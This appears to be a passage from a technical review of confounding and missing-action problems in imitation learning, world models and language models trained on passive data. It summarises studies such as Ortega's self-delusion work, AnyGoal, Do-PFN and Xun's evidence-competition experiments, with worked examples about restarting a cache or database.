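A sequence model, which predicts the next item from all those before it, can also mistake its own past actions for evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this self-delusion. In its smallest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, but the recordings omit what the expert knew. The model therefore chooses a box at random. If it then treats this choice like one of the expert's, it infers that the prize must be in that box and predicts success with certainty, although the correct probability is one half.

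A less extreme case shows how the mistake develops. Suppose a fault in either the cache or the database, with equal probability, causes an outage. An expert who knows which component is faulty restarts it 90% of the time. Restarting the faulty component ends the outage with probability 0.8, and restarting the other ends it with probability 0.2. A model trained on the expert's sessions without the diagnosis happens to restart the cache, and the outage continues.

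Let θ be the location of the fault, a the action and o the result. The wrong and correct updates are:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The wrong update includes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken action a given fault θ. This factor is 0.9 for a cache fault and 0.1 for a database fault, so choosing to restart the cache multiplies the odds of a cache fault by nine, while the restart's failure divides them by only four. The model chose without knowing the diagnosis, so its choice should not change the odds.

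| | Own action treated as the expert's | Own action treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a cache fault at the start | 50% | 50% |
| After choosing to restart the cache | 90% | 50% |
| After the restart fails | 69% | 20% |
| After a second cache restart fails | 84% | 6% |

With the wrong update, each failed cache restart increases the model's confidence that the cache is at fault. Ortega and colleagues produced similar behaviour with a simulated five-armed slot machine. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and an expert who knew the best arm pulled it 60% of the time. They ran each update three times, with 20 pulls per run. With the wrong update, the model settled on a bad arm in two runs, and in one of them it pulled the same bad arm 19 times and got five rewards. With the correct update, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of every run.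 Six short runs are only an illustration, but the model can get stuck this way because, under the wrong update, even an unrewarded pull doubles the odds that the pulled arm is the best one, relative to any other arm.

Language models face the same problem when they continue text that they partly wrote. With ordinary next-word prediction, a model treats a statement it invented earlier in a conversation as evidence of what the statement's writer knew. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the other observations reveal the hidden information, and potentially large when those observations are ambiguous.

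Their solution requires an expert during training. The model takes its own action, which stays in the history, and the expert then reveals what they would have done. Training adjusts the model towards the expert's action. Fixed recordings don't contain the expert's responses to the model's actions. If the model restarts the cache where the recorded expert restarted the database, the recording doesn't show what the expert would have done next. Another recording that begins with a cache restart may come from an outage with a different fault. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

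### Methods for recordings with hidden influences

Later methods make progress on fixed recordings by adding assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden influences that the expert can see from those the expert can't. In their example, airline staff set profit margins using what they know about seasons and events, which the data omit. Ticket prices also change with operating costs, which the staff don't know when they set the margins. A good imitator should infer the season from the history as well as it can, without copying the price changes that came from costs.

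Costs on nearby days are related, so recent prices help predict today's price even though they are no reason for the staff's decision. Shao and colleagues get round this with an instrument: the history up to k steps ago. It helps predict the present situation, but they assume that it carries no information about present costs. They also assume that costs are simply added to the price the staff intended. When they average over cases with the same old history, the cost fluctuations cancel. The policy π must then satisfy

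E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_(t−k)] = 0

where a_t is the recorded action, h_t the history up to now and h_(t−k) the old history. In practice, one model generates possible recent histories and actions from the old history, and the policy learns from these generated examples.

The researchers compared methods on 40 simulated trajectories of 500 steps each. In the ticket market, ordinary cloning performed about as badly as random choice, even with access to the history. The new method performed best, followed by an instrument-based method that Swamy and colleagues introduced in 2022 for influences hidden from the expert. The new method also performed best in three simulated robot tasks. Its advantage in the ticket market almost vanished at k=20, since a history that old contains little information about the current season.

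Shao and colleagues prove that the policy's total reward falls short of the expert's by at most T²(cεν + 2δ). T is the number of steps, ε is the remaining training error, ν is the weakness of the instrument, and c measures how much small errors matter given the noise. δ measures how much of the expert's private information the history does not reveal. Unless δ is zero, even a perfectly trained policy is not guaranteed to match the expert. They concede that developers generally cannot verify k from data, and that the assumption of added noise is unrealistic in healthcare.

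Another approach uses a causal diagram to choose which inputs the policy may see. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies it to a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The expert sees which way the robot faces, but the imitator has only a compass, and wind both disturbs the compass and pushes the robot. During training, the compass reading therefore correlates with the expert's turns partly because of the wind, and the correlation changes when the wind does. The diagram shows that the policy should not see the compass, which leaves positions, joint angles and velocities as inputs.

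Applying this test over thousands of steps would be impractical, so Tagor and colleagues applied it to a short window and reused the answer throughout. This assumes that influences reach back only a limited number of steps and that the causal structure stays the same. They then tested four imitation methods with and without the exclusion, using two robots and two sizes of maze. For the humanoid robot, the disturbance was a tremor that affected a vibration sensor. The figures are success rates under changed wind or tremors. SQIL and IQ-Learn also let the policy practise in the simulator.

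| Task | Expert | Cloning with exclusion | SQIL with exclusion | IQ-Learn with exclusion | Best method without exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

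The exclusion made a large difference for the four-legged robot. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences were within the margin of error. When the wind and tremors followed the same pattern as in training, methods that used the misleading sensor earned about the same reward as those that ignored it, and sometimes more, so testing only under those conditions would not have revealed the fault, as in Pong.

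Tagor and colleagues built a misleading sensor into these environments and gave their methods the correct diagram, which developers working with driving logs or web text do not have.

### From wrong causes to wrong effects

A confused policy is wrong about what caused an action, while a confounded consequence predictor is wrong about the action's effects. Training on the expert's sessions with the cache and the database can produce both errors. The policy may keep restarting the cache after it fails. The consequence predictor gives the first restart a 74% chance of ending the outage, whichever component someone proposes, because the expert's restarts worked that often. The actual chance is 50% when the person choosing the component does not know the diagnosis.

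Ortega and colleagues distinguish self-delusion from confounding in observational data. Their model can describe the expert's behaviour perfectly and go wrong only when it treats its own action as the expert's. Both problems have the same practical result in a model that predicts the consequences of actions. The model treats a proposed action as evidence of knowledge that the proposer may not have.

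The two errors can also occur separately. In the brake-light example, the camera sees the pedestrian, so a predictor could in principle learn what braking does even though the policy has learned the wrong reason to brake. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the same example with the road hazard as a hidden confounder that causes both the braking and the light. This model fits cases where the driver notices a hazard that the camera misses, and in those cases the predictor could also learn the wrong effect of braking. If the driver always brakes for pedestrians, the recordings also never show what happens when the driver doesn't.

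These experiments measured how well policies acted, so they cannot show how often consequence predictors make the corresponding error or how large it is. They suggest that forecasts of multi-step plans need particular care, because each proposed step enters the history as if the expert had chosen it. Suppose someone proposes restarting the cache a second time if the first restart fails. The predictor's estimate that the second restart will work rises to 77%, because an expert who restarts the cache twice is very probably dealing with a cache fault. For someone without the diagnosis, the true chance has fallen to 32%.

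## World models and actions missing from their training data

A model can be wrong about an action even when the log contains everything that influenced the choice. Suppose a program restarts a service whenever its memory use passes 90%, and never otherwise, and the log records memory use. Exchangeability holds because the log includes the only variable the program used to decide. But the program always restarted services above 90%, so positivity fails and we can't tell from the log whether the restarts help.

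### What can be missing

Sometimes nobody has ever taken the action. If no engineer has rolled the service back to last month's version, for example, the records look the same whether a rollback would fix outages or cause them, as in Yu's proof.

More often, people have taken the action, but not in the situation at hand. Engineers may have restarted the service hundreds of times but never during a backup. *AnyGoal* describes this gap by comparing the set of state and action combinations that occur in the training data with the larger set of all possible combinations of values that each occur somewhere in the data. A restart during a backup belongs only to the larger set.

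A sequence of actions can also be new even if each action is familiar. Suppose engineers have cleared the cache and have restarted the database, but never one right after the other. If the model sees the complete state of the system, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The new sequence then needs no new data, as long as engineers have taken each step from a state like the one it would now start from. But clearing the cache may put the database under a load that it never had during a recorded restart. The restart would then begin from an unfamiliar state, and if the log omits the load, nobody can tell this from the log.

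### How a model comes to ignore the action

*AnyGoal* derives what can happen when a developer trains an action-conditioned model on expert data. Let T(s′ | s, a) be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and let π(a | s) be the behaviour policy. Averaging over the expert's choices gives

T^π(s′ | s) = Σ_a T(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s)

A world model can forecast outcomes from the expert's habits without using the action. Where the expert nearly always does the same thing, this forecast is almost as accurate on the recordings as one that uses the action, so training does little to make the model use its action input.

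In the extreme case, the state fully determines the expert's action, π(s), and the next state is a fixed function T*(s, a). Consider the predictor

T̂(s, a) = T*(s, π(s))

A predictor that returns the result of the expert's action, whatever action it receives, has zero error on the expert's recordings because every action in them is the expert's. If trained on the restart program's log, such a predictor would forecast that a service at 95% memory use recovers when left alone, because every such service in the log was restarted.

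A model that has learned the true effects of actions also has zero error on these recordings, so its training loss is the same as that of a predictor that ignores the action. Trying other actions can distinguish the two, because if two actions lead to different results from the same state, the predictor that ignores the action must be wrong about at least one of them.

The derivation shows only that training permits this fault. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) gives a reason to expect it in robotics. The more precision a task demands, the less experts can vary their actions and still succeed, and a video model trained on their demonstrations may show success whatever command it is given. Recordings of delicate tasks would therefore contain the fewest examples of the mistakes that a planner most needs to predict.

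### Familiar movements with new goals

*AnyGoal* trained models on expert recordings of four simulated tasks, then tested them on eight new goals. Each goal required only familiar positions and actions, but in combinations that the recordings rarely or never contained. In Push-T, for example, the agent pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, so the experts usually move towards the block. One of the new goals is to reach a corner without touching the block.

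Five of the models learned from images. Three others received the true positions and angles, which separates errors in predicting motion from errors in vision. A planner searched for actions that would reach the goal according to the model, then carried them out in the simulator. The table gives success rates for three of the image models and one model given the true state.

| Goal | LeWorldModel (images) | Sensorimotor World Model (images) | DINO-WM (images) | AdaLN predictor (true state) |
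|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the block onto the target, as in training | 84.7% | 84.7% | 74.0% | 92.7% |
| Reach a corner without touching the block | 27.3% | 85.3% | 11.3% | 100% |
| Lay the block across the target, turned the other way | 46.0% | 32.0% | 40.7% | 70.7% |
| Push the block away from the target | 56.7% | 50.7% | 42.0% | 81.3% |

The model with the true state easily avoided the block, so recordings of agents approaching a block can be enough to learn how an agent moves in open space. Two of the image models failed badly at the same goal, perhaps partly because familiar positions in new combinations produce unfamiliar pictures. All four models did worse when the new goal involved pushing. Results were similar in a task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a slot. When the goal was to pull the peg out instead, success fell from 74% to 17% for the AdaLN predictor and from 70% to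 24% for the Sensorimotor World Model.

Prediction errors are harder to interpret. When the block had to lie across the target, the AdaLN predictor's one-step error was 476 times its error on the training task, but the training-task error was only 0.000005, and the planner still succeeded 71% of the time. A lower error does not guarantee better plans. On a new route in a simple navigation task, the one-step error of an image model called DriftWorld fell to 1% of its original value, while its planning success fell from 90% to 73%.

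The researchers checked whether the models were ignoring actions by keeping the state fixed, substituting other actions and measuring how much the prediction changed. It changed less where the goal most constrained the experts' behaviour, as the derivation suggests. They acknowledge that a prediction that changes little may still be correct. An agent pressed against a wall, for instance, responds to fewer commands. The test therefore supports the derivation but does not prove that it explains the failed plans.

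### Actions inferred from video

Most video doesn't record commands, so some developers infer them. A latent action model compares two successive frames and compresses the change into a short list of numbers, the latent action. A second network learns to reconstruct the later frame from the earlier one and these numbers. A world model can then train on ordinary video with latent actions as its action input. Developers later use a smaller set of robot recordings to link the latent actions to real commands.

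Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, point out that this training favors latent actions that encode anything that helps reconstruct the next frame. If the camera shakes while a hand picks up a cup, the latent action may encode the shake as well as the hand's movement. They call the shake a confounder because it then affects both the latent action and the next frame. Unlike the hidden trouble in the restart logs, the shake need not have affected what the person did, and the error is in how the action is measured.

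DreamDojo, a robot world model pretrained on human video, was tested for this fault. Given the same frame twice, its latent action model should have output almost no action, but its median response was 0.527. Its outputs for different actions in the same video were also more alike, on average, than its outputs for the same kind of action in different videos.

Wei and colleagues then retrained the latent action model in three ways. They gave errors on the hands, robot and handled objects more weight than errors in the background. They trained it to give similar latent actions to movements with the same verb, such as "pour" or "open", across different scenes. Finally, they penalised any response to identical frames, and the median response fell to 0.043.

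The correction carried over to the world model when it received real robot commands. With a command of zero, the robot in the video should stay still. In the original models it kept moving, with an average displacement error of 10.7 pixels in the 2-billion-parameter version and 9.4 in the 14-billion-parameter version. Retraining reduced these errors to 5.0 and 2.2 pixels. The results may also partly reflect missing data, since recordings of robots at work may contain few commands to stay still.

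The gains were much smaller when the commands came from a different video. The error fell from 24.4 to 22.6 pixels in the smaller model and from 24.8 to 21.1 in the larger one. Realism was also a poor guide to whether a model followed its commands, as a standard measure of picture quality accounted for only 14% of the variation in this error.

### What a log can reveal about its own gaps

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses a boat to explain that recorded actions and outcomes can reveal missing actions but can't rule out confounding. If an autopilot never turns hard, a list of its rudder angles will show that hard turns are missing. But if a skipper feels the current and steers against it, the log may contain every rudder angle and look complete despite the confounding.

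Even finding which actions are missing from the training data is hard with video. *AnyGoal* could estimate how far each new task overlapped with the training data because its simulators supplied the positions and angles. With raw video, researchers would first have to decide which differences between scenes matter.

The boat paper also proposes a way to answer counterfactual questions. Let μ(a) be the model's average prediction for the action taken, μ(a′) its prediction for another action, and z the observed outcome. The estimate of what would have happened under a′ is

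z + μ(a′) − μ(a)

Suppose the model predicts that one heading takes the boat 10 metres north and another takes it 10 metres west. The boat takes the northern heading and ends up 3 metres east of the predicted point. The method attributes those 3 metres to the current and adds the same eastward shift to the other prediction, which becomes 7 metres west.

This method works when the current adds its own push, but not when the disturbance changes the strength of the action. Suppose worn motors deliver 80% of a command on average, but this boat's motor delivers 50%. A command of 10 moves the boat 5 metres instead of the predicted 8. For a command of 20, the method adds the predicted difference, 16 − 8, to the observed 5 and gives 13 metres, but the boat would move only 10. This problem could be visible in a log, because the outcomes of different motors would be twice as spread out at 20 as at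 10. But equal spreads would not rule it out, since a disturbance could push the boat east on one heading and equally far west on another.

In four simulators, the method's predictions explained 86–96% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, up from 38–46%. The researchers chose the actions in these tests uniformly at random from the full range of commands, so the tests did not measure how well the method handles missing actions. If a′ never occurred in the training data, μ(a′) is an extrapolation, and the observed outcome corrects only the errors that μ(a′) shares with μ(a).

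### Penalties for unfamiliar actions

Researchers met this problem earlier in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from a fixed dataset without trying any actions. In 2019, Scott Fujimoto, David Meger and Doina Precup described extrapolation error, in which the program assigns unrealistic values to actions missing from the data. Because the program chooses the actions with the highest estimated values, it favours those it has overrated, and it can't discover the mistake because it never tries them. Fujimoto and his colleagues addressed this by keeping the policy close to the actions in the data.

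*AnyGoal* traces how later work extended this caution to learned world models. Two methods from 2020 are typical. MOPO subtracts a penalty proportional to the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL treats state-action pairs that the model has not learned well as leading to a bad final state, so the policy learns to avoid them. These penalties help a program choose cautiously, but they don't help an engineer predict what an untried repair would do. They also depend on the model being uncertain where it is wrong.

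Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, offer recent evidence that it often is. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and computed three warning signals:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
- how much the prediction shifts in the later steps of its generation
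- how much predictions differ between random seeds

On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's correlation with forecast quality was about 0.80 in absolute value. The researchers had to divide the signals by the amount of motion in the scene, because scenes with more motion otherwise raised all three.

These sequences came from the training tasks and contained the actions the original policies had taken. The correlation therefore doesn't establish that the signals would flag an unfamiliar action in a familiar scene. A model that ignores its action input could predict the expert's result for that action with every seed, and so appear confident. Hansen and Wang found that the signals were better than scene motion or the amount of data at identifying tasks in which the model ignored actions, but they compared whole tasks. Sampling more futures from the same model doesn't solve the problem either.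 According to *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026), extra samples reduce the random variation in an action's estimated score but leave its bias unchanged.

A more direct check is to shuffle the actions between recordings and see how much the model's error grows. On ten tasks absent from training, shuffling increased the error of Hansen and Wang's model by a factor of only 1.12, so the model was barely using the actions. Adding 50 recordings of random actions per task raised this ratio to 2.00, but the planning score was 0.228, lower than the 0.276 of a model without the new recordings. With 50 recordings of human play per task instead, the ratio was 2.42 and the score 0.362. The scores come from only three episodes per task. One likely explanation for the low score with random actions is that they seldom reach the states that matter for the task, so the data still lack the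 actions of interest in those states.

Developers can also give rare actions more weight in training. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* describes a weight equal to an action's probability under a uniform policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. With two possible actions, one that experts take 1% of the time gets a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50. If experts never take an action, the data contains no records of it to weight.

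### When extrapolation is justified

Some gaps in the data are harmless. If every restart in the log took place on a weekday, a forecast for a Sunday is probably still sound, because the memory that a restart frees doesn't depend on the day. But if no restart in the log took place during a backup, a forecast for one that does could be wrong, because it could interrupt a write and corrupt a file. The log contains no examples of either case, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how the service works.

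*AnyGoal* gives conditions under which a model can safely predict new combinations. Each part of the next state must depend on only a few inputs, and the training data must cover those inputs even if they lack the whole combination. The model must also have learned these dependencies correctly and recognise which regime applies, such as free movement or contact. If its error on part k is then at most ε_k, its total error for a new combination is at most

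√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²)

For four parts with errors of at most 0.01 each, the total error is at most 0.02. The paper presents this as a favourable case and does not claim that expert recordings are enough to learn the dependencies. Its experiments broadly fit the idea. Models given the true state generally planned well when the agent moved through open space and did worse when a new goal changed how the agent touched an object.

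An engineer can look for signs that an extrapolation is unsafe. If restarts in the log free less memory as load increases, the effect depends on load, and a forecast for a much higher load is doubtful. The engineer can also train several models that fit the log equally well and compare their forecasts for the new case. If the forecasts disagree, the log doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models with the same design and data can share a mistake. The most direct test is to try the action in the new situation.

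### Why new plans have the weakest coverage

The data become sparse quickly as a plan gets longer. Suppose engineers take the plan's next action with probability 0.2 at each of ten steps. In 100,000 recorded sessions, about 20,000 begin with the plan's first step. The probability that a session follows the whole plan is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million, so the log has only about a 1% chance of containing even one example. If engineers never take one of the plan's actions after completing the earlier ones, the probability is zero however long the log is.

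When a plan does not appear in the log, the model must assemble its forecast from fragments of other sessions. Each step can take the system further from the logged states, which adds to the errors that build up over any rollout. Plans may also be missing because engineers avoid actions they consider dangerous.

Searching for the best plan adds another error. Suppose 100 untried plans are equally good, and the forecasts of their success rates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The plan with the highest forecast will be overrated by about 12.5 points on average, compared with 7.7 points if there are only ten plans. The planner in the *AnyGoal* experiments scored 9,000 candidate sequences each time it planned.

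Observing the real state after each step and forecasting again prevents the model's errors about the state from accumulating. Hansen and Wang's planner, for example, forecast 32 steps ahead but planned again after 16. Forecasting again is less useful when an early step is irreversible, because the forecast for that step has to be right before anyone takes it.

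## Experiments that train language models on passive data

A language model's training is passive because the model doesn't choose the actions it reads about. The text may still describe interventions, however, and Yu's impossibility proof doesn't cover that case. Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring how much a model can learn from such descriptions, because nobody knows the full causal structure behind it. Researchers therefore generate training data from artificial worlds whose equations they wrote.

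### Reading about interventions

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next item in strings they wrote in a made-up language. The strings described worlds with four variables, each computed from the earlier ones with weights of −1, 0 or 1, plus a constant and a little noise. There are 59,049 such worlds, each with a four-letter name. Some strings gave a world's name, up to two interventions and the resulting values. Others contained a counterfactual question and its exact answer.

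For 1,000 of the worlds, the network was trained on data strings but no counterfactual answers. It could still answer counterfactual questions about these worlds, with predicted averages off by 0.016, compared with 2.237 for always guessing the overall average. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that it combined what it had learned about each world with a general procedure learned from the others. They could also read many of a world's weights from the network's internal activations. In one example, they altered the activations so that a weight of 0 read as 1, and the network's answers changed to those correct for the altered world.

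These worlds had no hidden confounders, and their variables followed a fixed order in which causes always came before effects. Observational records would therefore also determine the weights, because an analyst could regress each variable on the earlier ones. The experiment is good evidence that next-token prediction can produce a usable causal model, but it doesn't test whether a network can overcome confounding.

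### Learning how to experiment

A model might also learn a procedure for finding causes, then apply it to a system absent from its training data. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, gave the first clear demonstration that a model can learn to do this by imitation alone. They divide an expert's recorded behaviour into two stages. The expert first sets each variable of an unfamiliar system in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first stage is a fixed routine, so an imitator can copy it without any information about the system. The results give the imitator all the information it needs to choose well in the second stage.

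Ortega and colleagues described a self-delusion in which a model treats its own choices as evidence of what the expert privately knew. That problem does not arise here, because everything the expert knows about the system comes from experiments that appear in the recording.

The argument doesn't guarantee that a network will make good use of results unlike any in its training data. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues built systems of five variables, A to E, and changed the links between them and the strengths of those links in every episode. The agent had five steps to explore and was then told which variable to maximise. They trained it by behavioural cloning on an expert's episodes, leaving out every system in which D influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to raise E.

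The agent earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules did. Two rules followed correlations, one repeated whichever intervention had given the highest value, and one picked the intervention that had changed the goal most. An agent that had only memorised which variables affected which in training would have ignored D.

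In a second experiment, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue marked which ones. The agent learned to intervene once on each marked variable and leave the rest alone, even for sets of variables that had never appeared together in training.

Explanations also helped in a harder task with images, where the agent had to find the odd one out. Lampinen and colleagues report that explanations even allowed agents to generalise correctly from perfectly confounded training data. This is consistent with the impossibility proofs because an explanation is extra evidence. For example, if memory use and traffic are both high at every recorded restart, a reader can't tell from the measurements alone which one prompted the engineers, but could tell from a note reading "restarted because of the memory".

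The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. It could generalize intervention strategies to new cases when its prompt contained a few worked examples of experiments, with explanations and reasoning.

In all these experiments, the agent has to be able to intervene on the new system. Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that observing the system at test time was not enough. This requirement is a serious restriction for a consequence predictor, which people consult before anyone acts. A model that has learned to experiment might propose restarting one spare server to see what happens, but it couldn't predict the result.

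### When correlations and experiments conflict

A prompt can contain both observational and experimental evidence, as when an engineer pastes in last month's logs and the results of a small restart trial. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) tested what networks do when the two disagree. The paper is a single-author preprint that uses only synthetic data.

In each of Xun's 50 test worlds, a hidden factor pushed X and Y in opposite directions, so high values of X went with low values of Y in observational records even though raising X raised Y. In one world, the correlation was −0.86, but raising X by one unit raised Y by about 0.53. Xun trained small transformers (25.7 million parameters) to read a few records from a world and predict Y after someone set X.

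In the first experiment, the prompt contained only observational records, and the share of interventional examples in training ranged from 0 to 100%. Increasing this share made the networks predict larger effects, but still in the wrong direction.

This was a reasonable guess, as Xun acknowledges. The prompt didn't reveal the hidden factor, and for most pairs of variables in training the correlation gave the right answer. The test worlds were exactly the cases in which that guess is wrong.

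The main experiment used interventional training examples throughout and varied the records in the prompt. Xun fitted a line to each network's predictions at five values of X. A slope above 0.05 counted as the correct direction, one below −0.05 as reversed, and anything between as flat. The last column gives the predicted slope as a fraction of the true one, averaged over the worlds.

| Records in the prompt | Correct | Flat | Reversed | Predicted slope ÷ true slope |
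|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 | −0.29 |
| Observational and interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 | −0.09 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 | 0.42 |

The four reversals in the last row are no more than chance would produce. The records are noisy, and Xun calculates that even a perfect reader would get the direction wrong about 9% of the time.

Each row comes from a separate network trained on the kind of prompt it was tested on, so the table doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the prompt. To separate them, Xun erased the observational records from the prompts given to the middle row's network. The network then got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds, and its average slope rose from −0.09 to 0.56 times the true slope. Doubling the number of interventional records while keeping the observational ones did not help.

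Accuracy also fell as the number of observational records grew. With one observational record and four interventional ones, the network was right in 31 of 37 worlds. With two observational records it was right in 22, and with four in 17. Replacing the numbers in the observational records with zeros restored much of the lost accuracy, so the network was responding to the numbers and not just to the format of the records.

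These results are weakened by the design, because every effect in the training worlds and all 50 effects in the test were positive. A network that always predicted an increase would have scored 50 out of 50. Xun found that the networks had learned to predict increases even when the effect was negative. On problems adapted from the causal benchmark CLadder, the mixed-prompt network predicted increases for 25 of 27 negative effects, and the interventional-only network did so for 24. This bias may account for some of the 41 correct answers in the table and some of the recovery after erasure.

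For a fairer comparison, Xun then retrained the networks on worlds with effects in both directions. In worlds like those in training, the network with interventional prompts predicted slopes that averaged 0.74 times the true ones, while the network with mixed prompts averaged −0.06 times. A network can therefore infer an effect's direction from experimental records, but adding observational records to the prompt can prevent this. However, the bias towards positive answers remained on the CLadder problems.

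Xun repeated the main comparison with networks of 0.93 billion parameters. With mixed prompts, the larger network reversed the effect in 14 (31.8%) of the 44 worlds where its answers were readable. With interventional prompts, it reversed the effect in 3 of 50 worlds (6%), but it was right in only 14 and gave flat answers in 33, far worse than the small network. Xun cannot say whether too little training or an unsuitable recipe caused the decline. The results suggest that size alone doesn't remove the problem, but a network that performs this poorly is weak evidence about large models.

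### Low training loss from the wrong evidence

Text often reports consequences before causes. An incident report may open with the outage and describe the memory leak three paragraphs later. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) shows how this order can teach a network to rely on the wrong evidence. Its artificial worlds have a fixed causal graph, and each variable's value has a small chance of flipping sign at random. The variable's effects reflect that flip, so a network that reads them first can predict the flipped value better.

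Suppose a variable's causes set it to 1, but it flips to −1 with probability 0.1. A second variable copies the result, and the copy flips with the same probability. A network given only the causes minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0.8, which gives an error of 0.36. If it is also given the copy, it can predict 0.98 when the copy is 1 and 0 when the copy is −1, which cuts the error to 0.22. But its error relative to 1, the value set by the causes, rises from 0.04 to 0.18. Arpit proves that this trade-off holds generally in his setting, and his trained transformers showed it too.

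Those later traces don't exist yet when a network has to forecast what an action will do, so a network that has learned to depend on them may do badly, or may treat something else in the prompt as one. Putting causes first in the training text didn't solve the problem on its own. Arpit's remedy is to vary everything in the context except the true causes and train the network to give the same answer each time. This requires knowing which items are the causes. For natural language, he offers only a proof of concept on school mathematics problems with distracting sentences added.

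*Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap between prediction and causal knowledge. One world model predicted the next bit of its environment correctly 90.5% of the time but scored 0.24, where 1 is perfect, at identifying which variables influence which.

### Questions in place of experiments

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, claim to prove that standard ways of training and prompting language models cannot reliably separate similar causal graphs. Their theorem concerns a predictor that scores each answer as a weighted sum of features, with a limit B on the overall size of the weights. If two answers have features of length at most κ and a similarity of at least 1−δ, their scores differ by at most

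Bκ√(2δ)

With B=10, κ=1 and δ=0.0001, the difference can't exceed 0.14. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the texts describing two candidate graphs then share nearly all their words.

The inequality is sound, but it isn't about passive learning. A predictor of this type would face the same limit after training on perfect experiments, because the inequality doesn't depend on causation or on how the data were collected. The inequality applies to language models only if fine-tuning leaves their internal features almost unchanged, which the paper assumes. The main illustration is also mistaken. It describes a chain, A→B→C, and a fork, A←B→C, as distinguishable from the statistical premises, but the two imply the same independences, so no method could distinguish them on that basis, whatever the size of its weights.

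In the method Roy and Parbhoo propose, a language model suggests several candidate causal graphs. A separate program picks a question on which the graphs disagree, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The language model answers, and the program raises the probability of the graphs that agree with the answer. Roy and Parbhoo call these questions interventions, but nobody sets A and observes C. When the premises are consistent with two graphs, the model's answers add no evidence about which is correct. The proof that the procedure finds the right graph assumes that the model answers correctly more than half the time, which is much of what needed proving.

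Breaking a long deduction into short questions may still be useful. On Corr2Cause, a benchmark of small graphs, the model GLM-5.1 scored 34.2 out of 100 when asked directly and 93.2 when the deduction was broken up this way. A smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned on the task scored 92.0, so ordinary training can succeed on graphs of this size. The results on graphs of 7 to 24 variables are much harder to interpret, because the correct answer to all 18,000 questions was "no". A program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%, while the procedure scored 86.0% and a fine-tuned network scored 52.2%.

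### Networks that practise on simulated worlds

Some developers train transformers specifically to estimate effects from observational tables. Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Do-PFN*, repeat the following steps over millions of simulated worlds:

1. Draw a causal model at random.
2. Generate a table of observational records from it.
3. Set the action at random in the same world and record the outcomes.
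4. Train the network to predict those outcomes from the observational table, the action and the features present before the action.

The trained network requires only an observational table and a proposed action as input. It has 7.3 million parameters, and training took 48 hours on one graphics card. Robertson and colleagues tested it on six causal structures and more than 1,000 synthetic datasets. It was about as accurate as methods given the true causal graph, and more accurate than common methods that weren't given the graph.

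This is consistent with the impossibility proofs because the simulated worlds supply the missing information. The restart logs, for example, fit one world in which constant restarts would give an outage rate of 9.6% and another in which they would give 28.3%. If the first kind of world is nine times as common in the simulations, an ideal network's estimate is 0.9 × 9.6 + 0.1 × 28.3, or 11.5%. If the second is nine times as common, the estimate from the same logs is 26.4%, and more logs would not change either figure.

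Robertson and colleagues prove that their training gives the best possible approximation on average over the simulated worlds, but they note that the proof doesn't make every effect estimable. Ideally, the network's forecast becomes more spread out when the data don't determine the effect, and their tests suggest that it does. For a yes-or-no outcome such as an outage, though, the forecast is a single probability, so a reader can't tell whether 11.5% is a well-established risk or an average of the risks in two incompatible worlds.

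According to *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), networks of this type differ mainly in the causal structures their simulations allow. Do-PFN's simulations include worlds with hidden confounders, while other developers simulate only worlds in which the table contains every confounder. In *Causal Foundation Models*, an introduction to the field, Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026) say the main drawback of assuming that the table contains every confounder is that the assumption can't be tested. Given the restart logs, even an ideal network trained only on such worlds would repeat the manager's mistake.

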